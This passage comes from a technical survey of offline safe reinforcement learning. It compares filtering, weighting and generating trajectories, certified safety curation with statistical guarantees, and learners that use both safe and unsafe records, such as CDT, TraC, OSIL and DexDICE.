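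Their explanation is that a filter can't supply as much data as a weak learner needs. Two larger selections, with 18% and 25% unsafe trajectories, gave CPL costs of 63 and 35. The lowest cost came from the selection with the highest share of unsafe trajectories, which fits that explanation, but the runs varied too much to be sure. Another possibility is that the cleaner selections gave CPL too little contrast. It learns from pairs in which one clip is safer than the other, and a selection of mostly safe trajectories has fewer pairs that differ sharply.

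Making the filter stricter had opposite effects on plain cloning in Swimmer and Hopper. Haroon and Fleming used 200 labelled episodes to estimate what share of each dataset was safe. One filter kept that share of the trajectories, choosing those with the best safety scores. A stricter filter kept only the share given by a lower confidence bound on the estimate.

| Task | Cost, estimated share kept | Cost, cautious share kept | Budget |
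|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 33 | 3 | 20 |
| Swimmer | 15 | 59 | 20 |

Only 11% of Hopper's trajectories are safe, so a filter that keeps slightly too many lets in a lot of unsafe data. A filter that kept a fixed quarter of the Hopper data gave a cost of 60. Swimmer's dataset is much cleaner, and the cautious filter mostly removed data that the clone needed. Only 14.5% of the data it kept was unsafe. The worked example shows the same pattern, with strict filtering helping in the log with few safe trajectories and barely mattering in the other. The Swimmer result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 62 either side of the mean, so some training runs were probably fine and others terrible.

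### How much contamination is too much?

Haroon and Fleming compared the purity of the selection with the cost of the clone in 235 pairs of a selection and the policy cloned from it. Within a task, the unsafe share of the selection explained 41% of the variation in cost. Adding the distance of the selected trajectories' safety scores from the cutoff raised this to 49%. Purity is therefore a useful guide to how safe a clone will be, but even with both measures, about half the variation comes from other factors, including luck in training.

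Clones were quite tolerant of unsafe data. The clone stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections from eight tasks, with unsafe shares between 19% and 45%. Both failures were on Swimmer. CPL stayed within budget on 17 of the same selections and CDT on 14.

The difference between cloning and CDT is largest on PointGoal1, where the cost budget is 25. With 12% to 24% unsafe trajectories, CDT's cost was between 5 and 7. With 28% to 32%, it was between 29 and 54, while the clone's was between 11 and 16. A clone averages over its examples, so a safe majority can outweigh the rest. CDT is conditioned on a high reward and imitates the trajectories that earned one, which are often the unsafe ones in a contaminated selection. A selection that works for cloning may therefore contain too many unsafe trajectories for a learner that aims for high reward.

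Mislabelled records can also contaminate the selection. In the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward, to imitate episodes in which a bad policy got lucky. An outcome filter keeps all of them. In the example log with 600 safe trajectories, 10% relabelling would leave 40 unsafe ones in the selection, for a purity of 93.8%. In the log with 100 safe trajectories, purity would fall to 52.6%.

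Several methods got much worse as the share of outliers rose. CPQ did especially badly on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, where its reward fell sharply and its cost went up. The test is harsher than ordinary contamination because the false records combine high reward with low cost, and these methods favour that combination. A stricter cost threshold doesn't help if the recorded cost is wrong.

### Weighting trajectories instead of deleting them

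A filter gives every trajectory a weight of 1 or 0. Intermediate weights keep more data in use, but the selection is then worth fewer trajectories than it contains. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of trajectory $i$. With equal weights on $n$ trajectories it is exactly $n$, and if one trajectory has nearly all the weight it is close to 1.

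In the earlier log with 100 safe trajectories, the loose filter keeps 180, half of them safe. Suppose we give those 180 a weight of 10 and, instead of deleting the other 820, of which 10 are safe, keep them with a weight of 1. The effective sample size is then $2620^2/18820 \approx 365$, about twice as large as with deletion, but the safe trajectories have only 35% of the weight instead of 50%. Weighting gives finer control over the trade-off between sample size and purity, but doesn't remove it.

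Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, used weights to pick out rare good trajectories. They rescale each trajectory's total reward $G_i$ to between 0 and 1 and set

$$w_i \propto e^{G_i/\alpha} .$$

A small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the best trajectories, and a large one spreads it almost evenly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best trajectory counts about 22,000 times as much as the worst. The formula gives the weights that best balance a high weighted reward against an even spread of weights.

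The effective sample size appears in their analysis too. By Hoeffding's inequality, the weighted average of the logged rewards differs from the true average reward of the reweighted policy by more than $x$ with probability at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,n_{\text{eff}}\,x^2}{G_{\text{range}}^2}\right),$$

where $G_{\text{range}}$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals. The estimate is reliable as long as the weights don't pile up on a few trajectories. The inequality also requires weights that don't depend on luck, and weights based on results do depend on it unless the environment is deterministic. For lucky starting positions, Hong and colleagues have a partial fix: they subtract the reward that the logged behaviour would be expected to earn from the same start, and weight by the difference.

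They tested this on 32 datasets that mixed a small or moderate share of expert or medium-quality trajectories with random behaviour. With only 5% to 10% good trajectories, weighting let four learners, including plain cloning, perform about as well as they did on pure expert data. A hard cut that kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest reward did worse than no filter when only 1% of the data was good. This is because, in a log of 1,000 trajectories, the cut keeps 100, of which 10 are good, so it discards 90% of the data and the rest is still 90% random behaviour. On 30 ordinary datasets with plenty of good trajectories, weighting substantially improved plain cloning but made little difference to the other three learners.

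These tests had no safety constraint, and the method can't be applied unchanged to safety logs. In Hong and colleagues' data, the bad trajectories were random behaviour that earned little reward. In a safety log, the unsafe trajectories are often competent and fast, so weighting by reward would favour them.

Haroon and Fleming applied reward weights only after filtering for safety. On a HalfCheetah selection with 19% unsafe trajectories, cost stayed near zero at all three weighting strengths, and the middle strength raised the reward from about 2,100 to 2,270. On a selection with 34% unsafe trajectories, cost rose from 7 to 16 to 25 as the weighting got stronger, against a budget of 20.

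They calculate that such weights can quickly undo a filter. If every weight lies between $e^{-b}$ and $e^{b}$, weighting can multiply the odds of drawing an unsafe trajectory by up to $e^{2b}$. With $b = 1$, a selection that is 25% unsafe could in the worst case behave like one that is 71% unsafe.

### When there are too few safe trajectories to keep

Liu and colleagues deliberately made this problem severe by removing the higher-reward trajectories from the lower half of a dataset's cost range. They call the result a tempting dataset, because most of its high-reward trajectories are dangerous. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, methods trained on tempting data usually ended up with high rewards and high costs. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to make the policies safer.

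An outcome filter could still select only safe trajectories from such a dataset, but those that remain are timid, so the policy would learn only timid behaviour. Something similar happened without any tampering on DroneRun, where a simulated drone flies under a constraint. Haroon and Fleming's filter reduced the drone's constraint cost to zero, but its reward fell from 383 to 42.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, treat logs made up mostly of high-reward, unsafe trajectories as a harder class of problem. Their general method weights single steps, and its formula shows why weighting can fail on such a log. The ideal policy is

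$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the logged behaviour, $A$ and $A_c$ measure how much an action raises future reward and future cost, $\nu$ is the price put on cost, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights differ. If the log never contains the safe action, $\pi_\beta$ is zero there, and no weight can bring the action back.

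Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) confirmed this experimentally in *OASIS*. Weighting the data by both reward and cost worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but failed on a "tempting" dataset that lacked the necessary records. *OASIS* therefore generates new records instead.

OASIS uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Yao and colleagues train it on short runs of states from the log, each labelled with its total reward and cost. During training they sometimes hide the label, so the model learns to generate both with and without a target. To create a new run, they fix a starting state from the log, fill the later states with noise, and let the model clean the noise up step by step. At each step they push the result towards the target:

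$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{free}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{target}} - \epsilon_{\text{free}}),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{free}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ are the model's estimates of the noise without and with the target, and $w$ sets how hard to push. They choose the target cost to suit the budget. A second network then works out which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more estimate the rewards and costs. An ordinary offline safe learner trains on the result.

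The model might learn safe behaviour by combining the safe parts of unsafe trajectories. Suppose no delivery robot ever completed the long route, but some drove its first half before turning back towards the stairs, and others joined it halfway. Even if every trip in the log were unsafe, the log would still contain all the parts of a safe one. If no robot had ever entered the second half, the model would have to work out that half without any examples.

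To show why moving the data helps, Yao and colleagues bound the gap between the learned policy's discounted cost and that of the best safe policy by

$$\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(D_{\text{states}} + D_{\text{actions}}\right).$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $D_{\text{states}}$ is the total variation distance between the states in the dataset and those the best safe policy would visit, and $D_{\text{actions}}$ is the average distance between the two policies' choices in the states that the best safe policy visits. With a maximum cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.1 in either can add as much as 20 to the cost. A filter can reduce $D_{\text{states}}$ only by deleting data, which leaves gaps wherever the best safe policy's states were rare. Generated data can fill some of these gaps.

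Yao and colleagues report that OASIS was safer and earned more reward than the established methods they compared it with. But generated records can be contaminated too. A run counts as safe because a network trained on the original log predicted a low cost for it, and that log may have few examples of safe behaviour to learn from. If the prediction is wrong, the new dataset looks pure but contains unsafe behaviour, and nobody can check the run against a real outcome because it was generated.

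## Can the purity of a filtered dataset be guaranteed?

Someone would have to judge every trajectory in a selection to measure its purity exactly, and could then delete the unsafe ones. Judging a random sample takes much less work and can still show that the unsafe share is probably below some limit. Factories have accepted or rejected batches of parts on this basis since the 1920s. Haroon and Fleming apply the idea to training data and call it certified safety curation. They know of no earlier work that certifies the contents of a training set for offline reinforcement learning or imitation.

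### How the procedure works

The user sets $\alpha$, the largest unsafe share they will accept in the selection, and $\delta$, the risk they will accept of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit. Most of the experiments used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

Haroon and Fleming first rank the log's trajectories by their average safety value, which they learned from comparisons of 1,000 pairs of clips per task. They also fix twelve cutoffs in advance, ranging from the best-scoring 15% of trajectories to the best-scoring 70% in steps of 5 percentage points.

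They wait until this point to draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole log and label each one as over or under budget. The strictest cutoff keeps 15% of the log, so about 30 of the 200 will lie above it. If very few of those 30 are over budget, the cutoff passes and the procedure tests the next one, which has about 40 labelled trajectories above it. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies the last cutoff that passed. They then train a policy to imitate every trajectory above that cutoff, labelled or not.

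If even the strictest cutoff fails, the procedure still returns a dataset but marks it as uncertified. It sets the dataset's size using a conservative estimate of how much of the log is safe.

### One test

Let the selection contain $N$ trajectories, of which $m$ have labels and $k$ of those are unsafe. The smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the limit is $K = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1$. If the selection had exactly $K$, the probability of finding $k$ or fewer in the sample would be

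$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}} .$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement from a finite collection. The selection passes if $p \le \delta$. If the selection had more than $K$ unsafe trajectories, a clean sample would be even less likely, so checking $K$ is enough.

With 30 labels and a limit of 25%, the simpler binomial formula approximates well. It gives a probability of 0.098 for 4 or fewer unsafe episodes and 0.203 for 5 or fewer, so the selection passes with at most 4. For a selection of 300 trajectories, the exact values are 0.080 and 0.177, which give the same cutoff.

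Four out of 30 is only 13%, so the sample has to be about twice as clean as the limit requires, and many acceptable selections fail.

| True unsafe share of the selection | Chance of passing with 30 labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 0.2% |

### Proposition 1

Running up to twelve tests would normally give a bad selection up to twelve chances to pass by luck. The usual precaution is to divide the permitted risk $\delta$ by the number of tests, which makes each one much harder to pass. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid this division when tuning a trained model, for example when choosing how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. Each test can use the full $\delta$ if the order of the tests is fixed beforehand and testing stops at the first failure.

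Haroon and Fleming's Proposition 1 carries this over to datasets:

$$\Pr\big[\text{the procedure issues a certificate and the unsafe share exceeds } \alpha\big] \le \delta .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure does not certify any selection whose unsafe share exceeds $\alpha$. Because it tests the cutoffs in order, it can certify a bad selection only if it passes the first cutoff whose selection exceeds $\alpha$. The probability of that mistake is at most $\delta$. Later mistakes can happen only in runs that have already made this one, so they do not increase this probability.

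The proof doesn't require the safety scores to be accurate. A useless score puts unsafe trajectories near the top of the ranking, and the test then usually fails. But the scores and cutoffs must be fixed before anyone draws the labelled sample, and every trajectory must be equally likely to enter it. Labelling the 200 most recent episodes, or the 200 easiest to judge, would break the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to this log, not to data that the same robots record next year.

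On PointGoal1, stopping at the first failure produced a certificate in 65% of simulated draws, compared with 30% for dividing the risk among the twelve cutoffs.

### When the procedure refuses

The procedure issues a certificate if and only if the strictest cutoff passes its test. Haroon and Fleming use this to calculate the exact probability of a certificate (Proposition 3). The safety score affects that probability only through the number of unsafe trajectories it leaves in the top 15%.

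If every selection on the list has an unsafe share above $\alpha$, any certificate would be false, so by Proposition 1 the chance of getting one is at most $\delta$. The bound is the same with 200 labels or 2,000, because labelling a selection doesn't make it purer (Proposition 2). On PointGoal2, the chance of getting a certificate stayed at 5% or less with 50 to 400 labels.

The exception is when someone has enough labels to delete unsafe trajectories instead of only counting them. BC-Safe labels the whole log and deletes every trajectory over budget, which gives a purity of 100%. Haroon and Fleming note that dropping the unsafe trajectories found in the sample could only improve the selection, but they didn't do this in their experiments.

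If the best available selection has a smaller unsafe share than the limit allows, more labels help, and the number needed depends on the margin between the two. On PointGoal1, the margin was 12.7 percentage points, and about 140 labels gave an even chance of a certificate. HalfCheetah, with a margin of 6.1 points, needed about 500 labels for the same chance, and CarGoal2, with 3.7 points, needed about 1,060. Halving the margin roughly triples the number of labels needed. A user can estimate this number from a small first sample before labelling more, but the final test should then use a fresh sample.

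Stricter limits require many more labels, even for very clean data. By the binomial approximation, a selection with no unsafe episodes in its sample needs 9 labels above the cutoff to pass at $\alpha = 0.25$, 22 at 0.10, 45 at 0.05 and about 2,300 at 0.001. With roughly 30 labels above the strictest cutoff, a selection can pass at 0.10 only if its sample contains no unsafe episodes, and it cannot pass at 0.05. This is why Haroon and Fleming got almost no certificates at 0.10 and none at 0.05. At 0.40, they got certificates on eight of the nine running and goal-seeking tasks.

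These limits are far too loose for rare accidents. Only 5% of the trips in the delivery robot's log end in a fall, so the unfiltered log already meets a 25% limit, and a certificate at that level would give no useful information about the stairs.

### Twelve safe policies and four certificates

With 200 labels per task, the procedure produced policies within budget on 12 of the 15 DSRL tasks, matching BC-Safe, but it issued certificates on only four tasks. The other eight within-budget policies were trained on data from the uncertified fallback.

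| Certified task | Labelled trajectories above the chosen cutoff | $p$ | True unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 28 | 0.014 | 19.2% |
| Walker2d | 42 | 0.027 | 13.9% |
| CarGoal1 | 31 | 0.068 | 17.5% |
| PointGoal1 | 28 | 0.044 | 12.2% |

All four selections were within the 25% limit. Although each certificate required 200 labels, the deciding test used 28 to 42 of them. The rest belonged to trajectories that the filter discarded.

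The gap between twelve and four exists partly because cloning tolerates some unsafe data, particularly trajectories only just over budget. A selection may therefore be too impure to certify and still produce a policy within budget. With the same settings, the policies for five tasks from BulletSafetyGym all stayed within a budget of 10. The procedure certified one of these tasks in every run and another in one run out of five, but never certified the other three.

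To check the guarantee, Haroon and Fleming redrew the labelled sample 2,000 times for each combination of task, trained score and sample size. The highest rate of false certification was 0.078, below the permitted 0.1. This tests the implementation more than the theory, since the redraws satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design.

A certificate can also show when it is reasonable to select for high reward. On the four certified tasks, Haroon and Fleming kept only the highest-reward half of the selection, and the policies still stayed within budget. When they did the same with Hopper's uncertified selection, the average cost rose from 3 to 82, against a budget of 20.

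The clip comparisons were not essential. A classifier trained on 100 of the labels, with the other 100 held back for the tests, got certificates in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the original method. The test labels have to be separate from the training labels, because testing a classifier on its own training examples would make the data it selects look cleaner than it is.

### How often are certificates wrong?

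Proposition 1 counts false certificates as a share of all runs, including those that end in refusal. Someone holding a certificate wants to know what share of certificates are false, which is a different number:

$$\Pr[\text{false} \mid \text{certified}] = \frac{\Pr[\text{certified and false}]}{\Pr[\text{certified}]} \le \frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{certified}]} .$$

This can be far above $\delta$ if certificates are rare. The table shows results from the 2,000 redraws with 200 labels, averaged over three versions of the safety score.

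| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| CarGoal2 | 16% | 2.1% | 13% |
| Swimmer | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | under 1% | 0.4% | 100% |
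| Hopper | 0% | 0% | – |

If 1,000 teams each labelled a random sample of the PointGoal2 log, about 950 would correctly be refused a certificate. The other 50 or so would get a false certificate because their samples happened to look much cleaner than the log. The procedure would still meet its guarantee, since fewer than 100 of the 1,000 teams would be misled.

For the same reason, a team must not keep drawing new samples until one passes. The guarantee applies to a single run. With a 4.7% chance of a false certificate each time, twenty attempts on PointGoal2 would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false certificate.

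The sample can also be used to put an upper limit on the chance that a certificate is false. The procedure uses the counts above the strictest cutoff to estimate how likely a certificate was, then divides $\delta$ by a cautious version of that estimate. Haroon and Fleming compared this limit with the true rate in 40 combinations of task and trained score. The limit was at least as high as the true rate in all 24 combinations where at least a tenth of draws gave certificates, but in only one of the other 16. It therefore usually fails as a warning where certificates are rare, which is also where they are least trustworthy.

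### Errors in the 200 labels

All the labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the labels used for the tests were never wrong. Haroon and Fleming randomly flipped up to 30% of the clip comparisons, and the false-certification rate never exceeded 0.1. But those comparisons only train the safety score. The guarantee relies instead on the 200 budget labels, and Haroon and Fleming did not add errors to those.

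Suppose that a selection is 40% unsafe, and that a tired reviewer misses half of the unsafe episodes. The selection then appears to be 20% unsafe and passes the 30-label test 26% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the labels were correct. More labels from the same reviewer would make the selection even more likely to pass, because the apparent unsafe share is below the limit. A reviewer who mislabels safe episodes as unsafe causes extra refusals, which are less serious.

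### Pure data and unsafe policies

The certificate covers only the training set, so a policy trained on that set can still be unsafe. In the delivery robot's log, the 950 trips without a fall are 100% pure, but a policy cloned from them falls on 4.74% of its trips.

In the experiments, Swimmer is the clearest example of a dataset that met the limit on unsafe data but still produced an unsafe policy. The uncertified fallback selection was only 14.5% unsafe, against a limit of 25%, but the cloned policy's average cost was 58.9, against a budget of 20, probably because the selection left too little data to train on.

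A policy trained on perfectly pure data can still be unsafe. BC-Safe trains only on safe trajectories, yet its policies exceeded the budget on three of the 20 tasks in the two suites. Haroon and Fleming attribute the large violations to cloning errors.

Theory suggests that cloning errors can grow very quickly in robots. The standard bounds on cloning count how often the clone chooses a different action from the expert. But steering angles and motor forces are continuous, so a clone almost never matches a deterministic expert exactly, and a difference of a thousandth of a degree counts as much as a wrong turn. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measure the size of the errors instead. They study systems in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the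 expert controls it. They prove that even in such systems, there are tasks on which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If an error grew by 5% per step, a deviation of 0.001 would become 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates the demonstrations closely will therefore be wrong for one of the two systems, where small errors will compound. Applying no control would keep both systems stable but would imitate the experts poorly. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

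This result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, because it depends on the form of the policy, not how it was trained. But Simchowitz and colleagues found much smaller errors with policies that commit to several actions at a time or generate actions with a diffusion model. They also proved that ordinary cloning works well if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough. The policies that produced DSRL's data acted fairly randomly, which may help explain why cloning does so well on most of DSRL's tasks. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case.

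### Certifying the policy itself

Testing the finished policy is more direct. Its episodes are independent trials, so the number that exceed the budget can be used to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of exceeding it, using the Clopper–Pearson method for exact confidence bounds on proportions. Haroon and Fleming ran every policy from their procedure for 100 episodes. Pooled over the 15 tasks, the chance of exceeding the budget was at most 22.4%, with 90% confidence, about the same as for BC-Safe.

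They also ran 2,000 new episodes per policy to calculate an upper bound on its average cost. On 10 of the 15 tasks, this bound was within budget for all five training runs. On PointCircle1, three runs had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had 27.6 and 59.1, against a budget of 25. The size and purity of the training data barely helped predict which runs would go wrong, so a certificate on the data could not have revealed the two policies that exceeded the budget.

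*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter acceptance test for policies bought from an outside supplier. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds the safety budget. The policy passes if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. GS and colleagues tested 12 policies for 10,000 episodes each. The policies came from four training methods, and all were trained online in simulators. Only two passed, even with a safety budget of 100, four times the one Haroon and Fleming used for goal-seeking tasks. Another narrowly missed, with an observed failure rate of 4.6% and an upper limit of 5.1%. One of the two that passed, a goal-seeking policy, failed in 68% of episodes when they added moderate random noise to its sensors and motors.

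Tests like these require running the policy, which offline training is meant to avoid. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 episodes, even if none of them fail. Running the delivery robot's clone for 10,000 trips would cause about 470 falls. A certificate on the data can be obtained before any policy exists and without risk to anyone, and it remains valid for every policy later trained on the same selection.

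In principle, one could test a policy using only the log, by giving more weight to logged trajectories that resemble what the new policy would do. This is called importance sampling. The weight of a trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of

$$\frac{\text{probability of the logged action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the logged action under the behaviour policy}} .$$

Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions by coin toss and the new policy is deterministic. Each factor in a trajectory's weight is then either 2 or 0. After 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million has a weight above zero, and that weight is about a million. The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, and DSRL episodes often last 1,000 steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this growth the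 "curse of horizon". Jiang and Xie point out that it occurs even when the log has plenty of data on every action, and much of their survey covers methods that avoid it under further assumptions.

Testing the policy is much easier for language models, because developers can generate answers to test prompts without showing them to anyone. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts, train the model on the rest under a deliberately strict harm limit, and test its answers to the held-back prompts. If the upper confidence limit on average harm is low enough, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", much as certified safety curation can leave a dataset uncertified. A second model, trained on human comparisons, scores the harm in each answer, so the test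 will miss any kind of harm that this second model consistently misses.

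## Does filtering beat learning from safe and unsafe records together?

An outcome filter deletes the 50 trips with a fall, which are the only evidence in the delivery robot's log that the shortcut is dangerous. A learner that kept every record and estimated each route's fall rate correctly would always take the long route if no falls were allowed, while a policy cloned from the safe trips falls on 4.74% of trips.

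There is a good case for keeping unsafe records and labelling them as counter-examples. The case is stronger for methods such as FISOR, which fail when the log has no violations to learn from. But if the learner doesn't use the labels correctly, it has many examples of unsafe behaviour to copy, often with high rewards.

### CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) adds a penalty for cost to the usual estimates of future reward. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, describe it as treating unsafe actions like actions that are missing from the data, so that both get low values. COptiDICE instead gives each logged state-action pair a weight,

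$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)},$$

the ratio of how often a policy would visit that pair to how often the log contains it. It looks for the weights that earn the most reward within the budget, and then derives a policy from them.

Both methods compare an estimated cost with a fixed budget, so the estimate has to be right in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues point out in their decision-transformer paper that errors in reward matter less. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the best action still ranks first, but if every cost estimate is 5 too low, a policy with a true cost of 14 appears to meet a budget of 10.

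Their own method, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), avoids this comparison. It is a decision transformer that takes the remaining reward and the remaining cost as inputs. A user who enters 80 and 10 asks for the actions that, in the log, came before another 80 points of reward and 10 of cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost the robot just received from these inputs. Unsafe trajectories stay in the training data with their high costs attached, and ideally they influence the policy only when someone asks for a high cost.

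The target reward and the cost limit can conflict. Suppose the best logged trajectory with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 80, and the user asks for 100 within the same limit. The policy might then fall short on reward or exceed the cost limit. Liu and colleagues handle this by adding training examples for impossible requests. They copy the best safe trajectory and relabel it as if it had met the request. If that trajectory had a cost of 8, they would add 20 to every remaining-reward figure and 2 to every remaining-cost figure.

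On five running and circling tasks with a cost budget of 10, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the budget with the relabelled examples and 1.54 times without them. BC-Safe's was 0.39 times the budget. BC-Safe and CDT with the relabelled examples both stayed within budget on all five tasks, but CDT earned more reward, 83 against 71 on a scale where 100 is the best in the data.

### TraC's two sets of trajectories

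Gong and colleagues' method, TraC, trains on trajectories labelled desirable or undesirable. The desirable ones are safe and have high rewards. The undesirable ones include every unsafe trajectory and can also include the safe ones with the lowest rewards.

The obvious way to use a bad trajectory is to reduce the log-probability of its actions. But a log-probability has no lower bound, so training could go on improving its score forever by pushing a few bad actions closer and closer to zero. TraC avoids this by using the same score $\psi$ as the later PReSa method, which compares the new policy with a clone of the whole log. Training minimises

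$$-\log \sigma(\psi) \;\text{ for desirable trajectories}, \qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi)\big) \;\text{ for undesirable ones},$$

where $\sigma(\psi) = 1/(1+e^{-\psi})$. The push against a bad trajectory has strength $\sigma(\psi)$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and only 0.007 at a score of −5. Once the policy has become unlikely to repeat a trajectory, training mostly leaves it alone.

For the delivery robot, the result depends on the weight given to the falls. Suppose the 950 uneventful trips are desirable, the 50 falls are undesirable, rewards are ignored and the score's scaling constant is 1. If every trip has the same weight, the policy takes the shortcut 46% of the time, compared with 47% for a policy cloned from the safe trips. If the 50 falls together weigh as much as the 950 other trips, the policy takes the shortcut 20% of the time and the fall rate drops to 2%. Including the falls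 therefore helps in this example, but someone has to choose their weight.

Gong and colleagues trained policies on three tasks using only undesirable trajectories, only desirable ones, or both. With only undesirable trajectories, the policy earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs, because it had learned what to avoid but not what to do. Training on only desirable trajectories gave high rewards at fairly low cost, but using both sets gave the best results.

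This is the most direct evidence that counter-examples help, but it comes from just three tasks. The version with only desirable trajectories also wasn't a pure filter, because TraC starts from a policy cloned from the whole log, including the unsafe records. Across the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, leaving out this cloning step raised the average cost from 0.52 to 2.71 times the budget and cut the reward from 0.61 to 0.12.

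The next table gives average results on all 38 DSRL tasks, with reward first and then cost as a multiple of the budget.

| Suite | BC-Safe | CDT | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

TraC achieved higher reward than BC-Safe in every suite and met the average budget on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task. On the driving tasks, its reward was almost three times as high at about the same safety cost. Some of this advantage may not come from the unsafe records, because TraC also favours high-reward trajectories and BC-Safe ignores reward. The comparison doesn't include a policy cloned from only the highest-reward safe trajectories, which would be a fairer baseline.

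### A few bad examples

Labelling every trajectory takes work, but people often have a few clear examples of bad behaviour, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a small set of unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled set. All the trajectories have high rewards, but the unlabelled ones range from safe to unsafe.

OSIL first trains a network to assign each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, so that a bad trajectory usually gets a higher total than an unlabelled one. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the unlabelled set contains bad trajectories too, but on average they point the right way. A second training objective gives nearby steps of the same trajectory similar internal representations. OSIL then clones the unlabelled set with a penalty for predicted cost, by minimising

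$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big].$$

Here $Q_c$ is the predicted future cost from the starting state $s_0$, and $\alpha$ grows when the policy's choices have a higher predicted cost than the logged ones. The method needs no reward labels because it assumes all the data is worth imitating.

On the harder point-robot circle task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad examples from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. Safety got gradually worse, although OSIL still did better than the other methods they tried. Fewer examples cover fewer kinds of bad behaviour, so the cost network has less to learn from.

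So unsafe examples carry useful information, but the experiment doesn't show that penalising cost is the best way to use it. One could instead use the same cost network to score whole trajectories and drop the worst before cloning, but none of the comparison methods did this. Burnwal and colleagues also measured safety relative to a CDT policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and OSIL roughly matched it. That policy may be a weak standard, because CDT exceeded the budget on four of OSIL's six tasks in separate experiments by Haroon and Fleming.

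### Safe examples and fast ones

A robot's safest recordings may be slow, and its fastest ones may be unsafe. DexDICE, which Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, designed for this situation, uses a few trajectories of each kind plus a large unlabelled log. Let $d_{\text{fast}}$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ describe how often state-action pairs occur in the behaviour behind each set. DexDICE looks for the behaviour $d$ that solves

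$$\min_d\; D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_{\text{fast}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } d_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = 0,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions. The safe examples determine which actions the robot may take, but not how often. If the cautious operator drove at walking pace 95% of the time and at a jog for the other 5%, the robot may jog all the time. A penalty for departing from the safe examples would pull it back towards walking pace.

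One classifier estimates how typical each pair is of the safe set, and a second does the same for the fast set. The safety cutoff rejects about 1% of the pairs known to be safe. The method then trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the log, with weights that favour fast behaviour above the cutoff.

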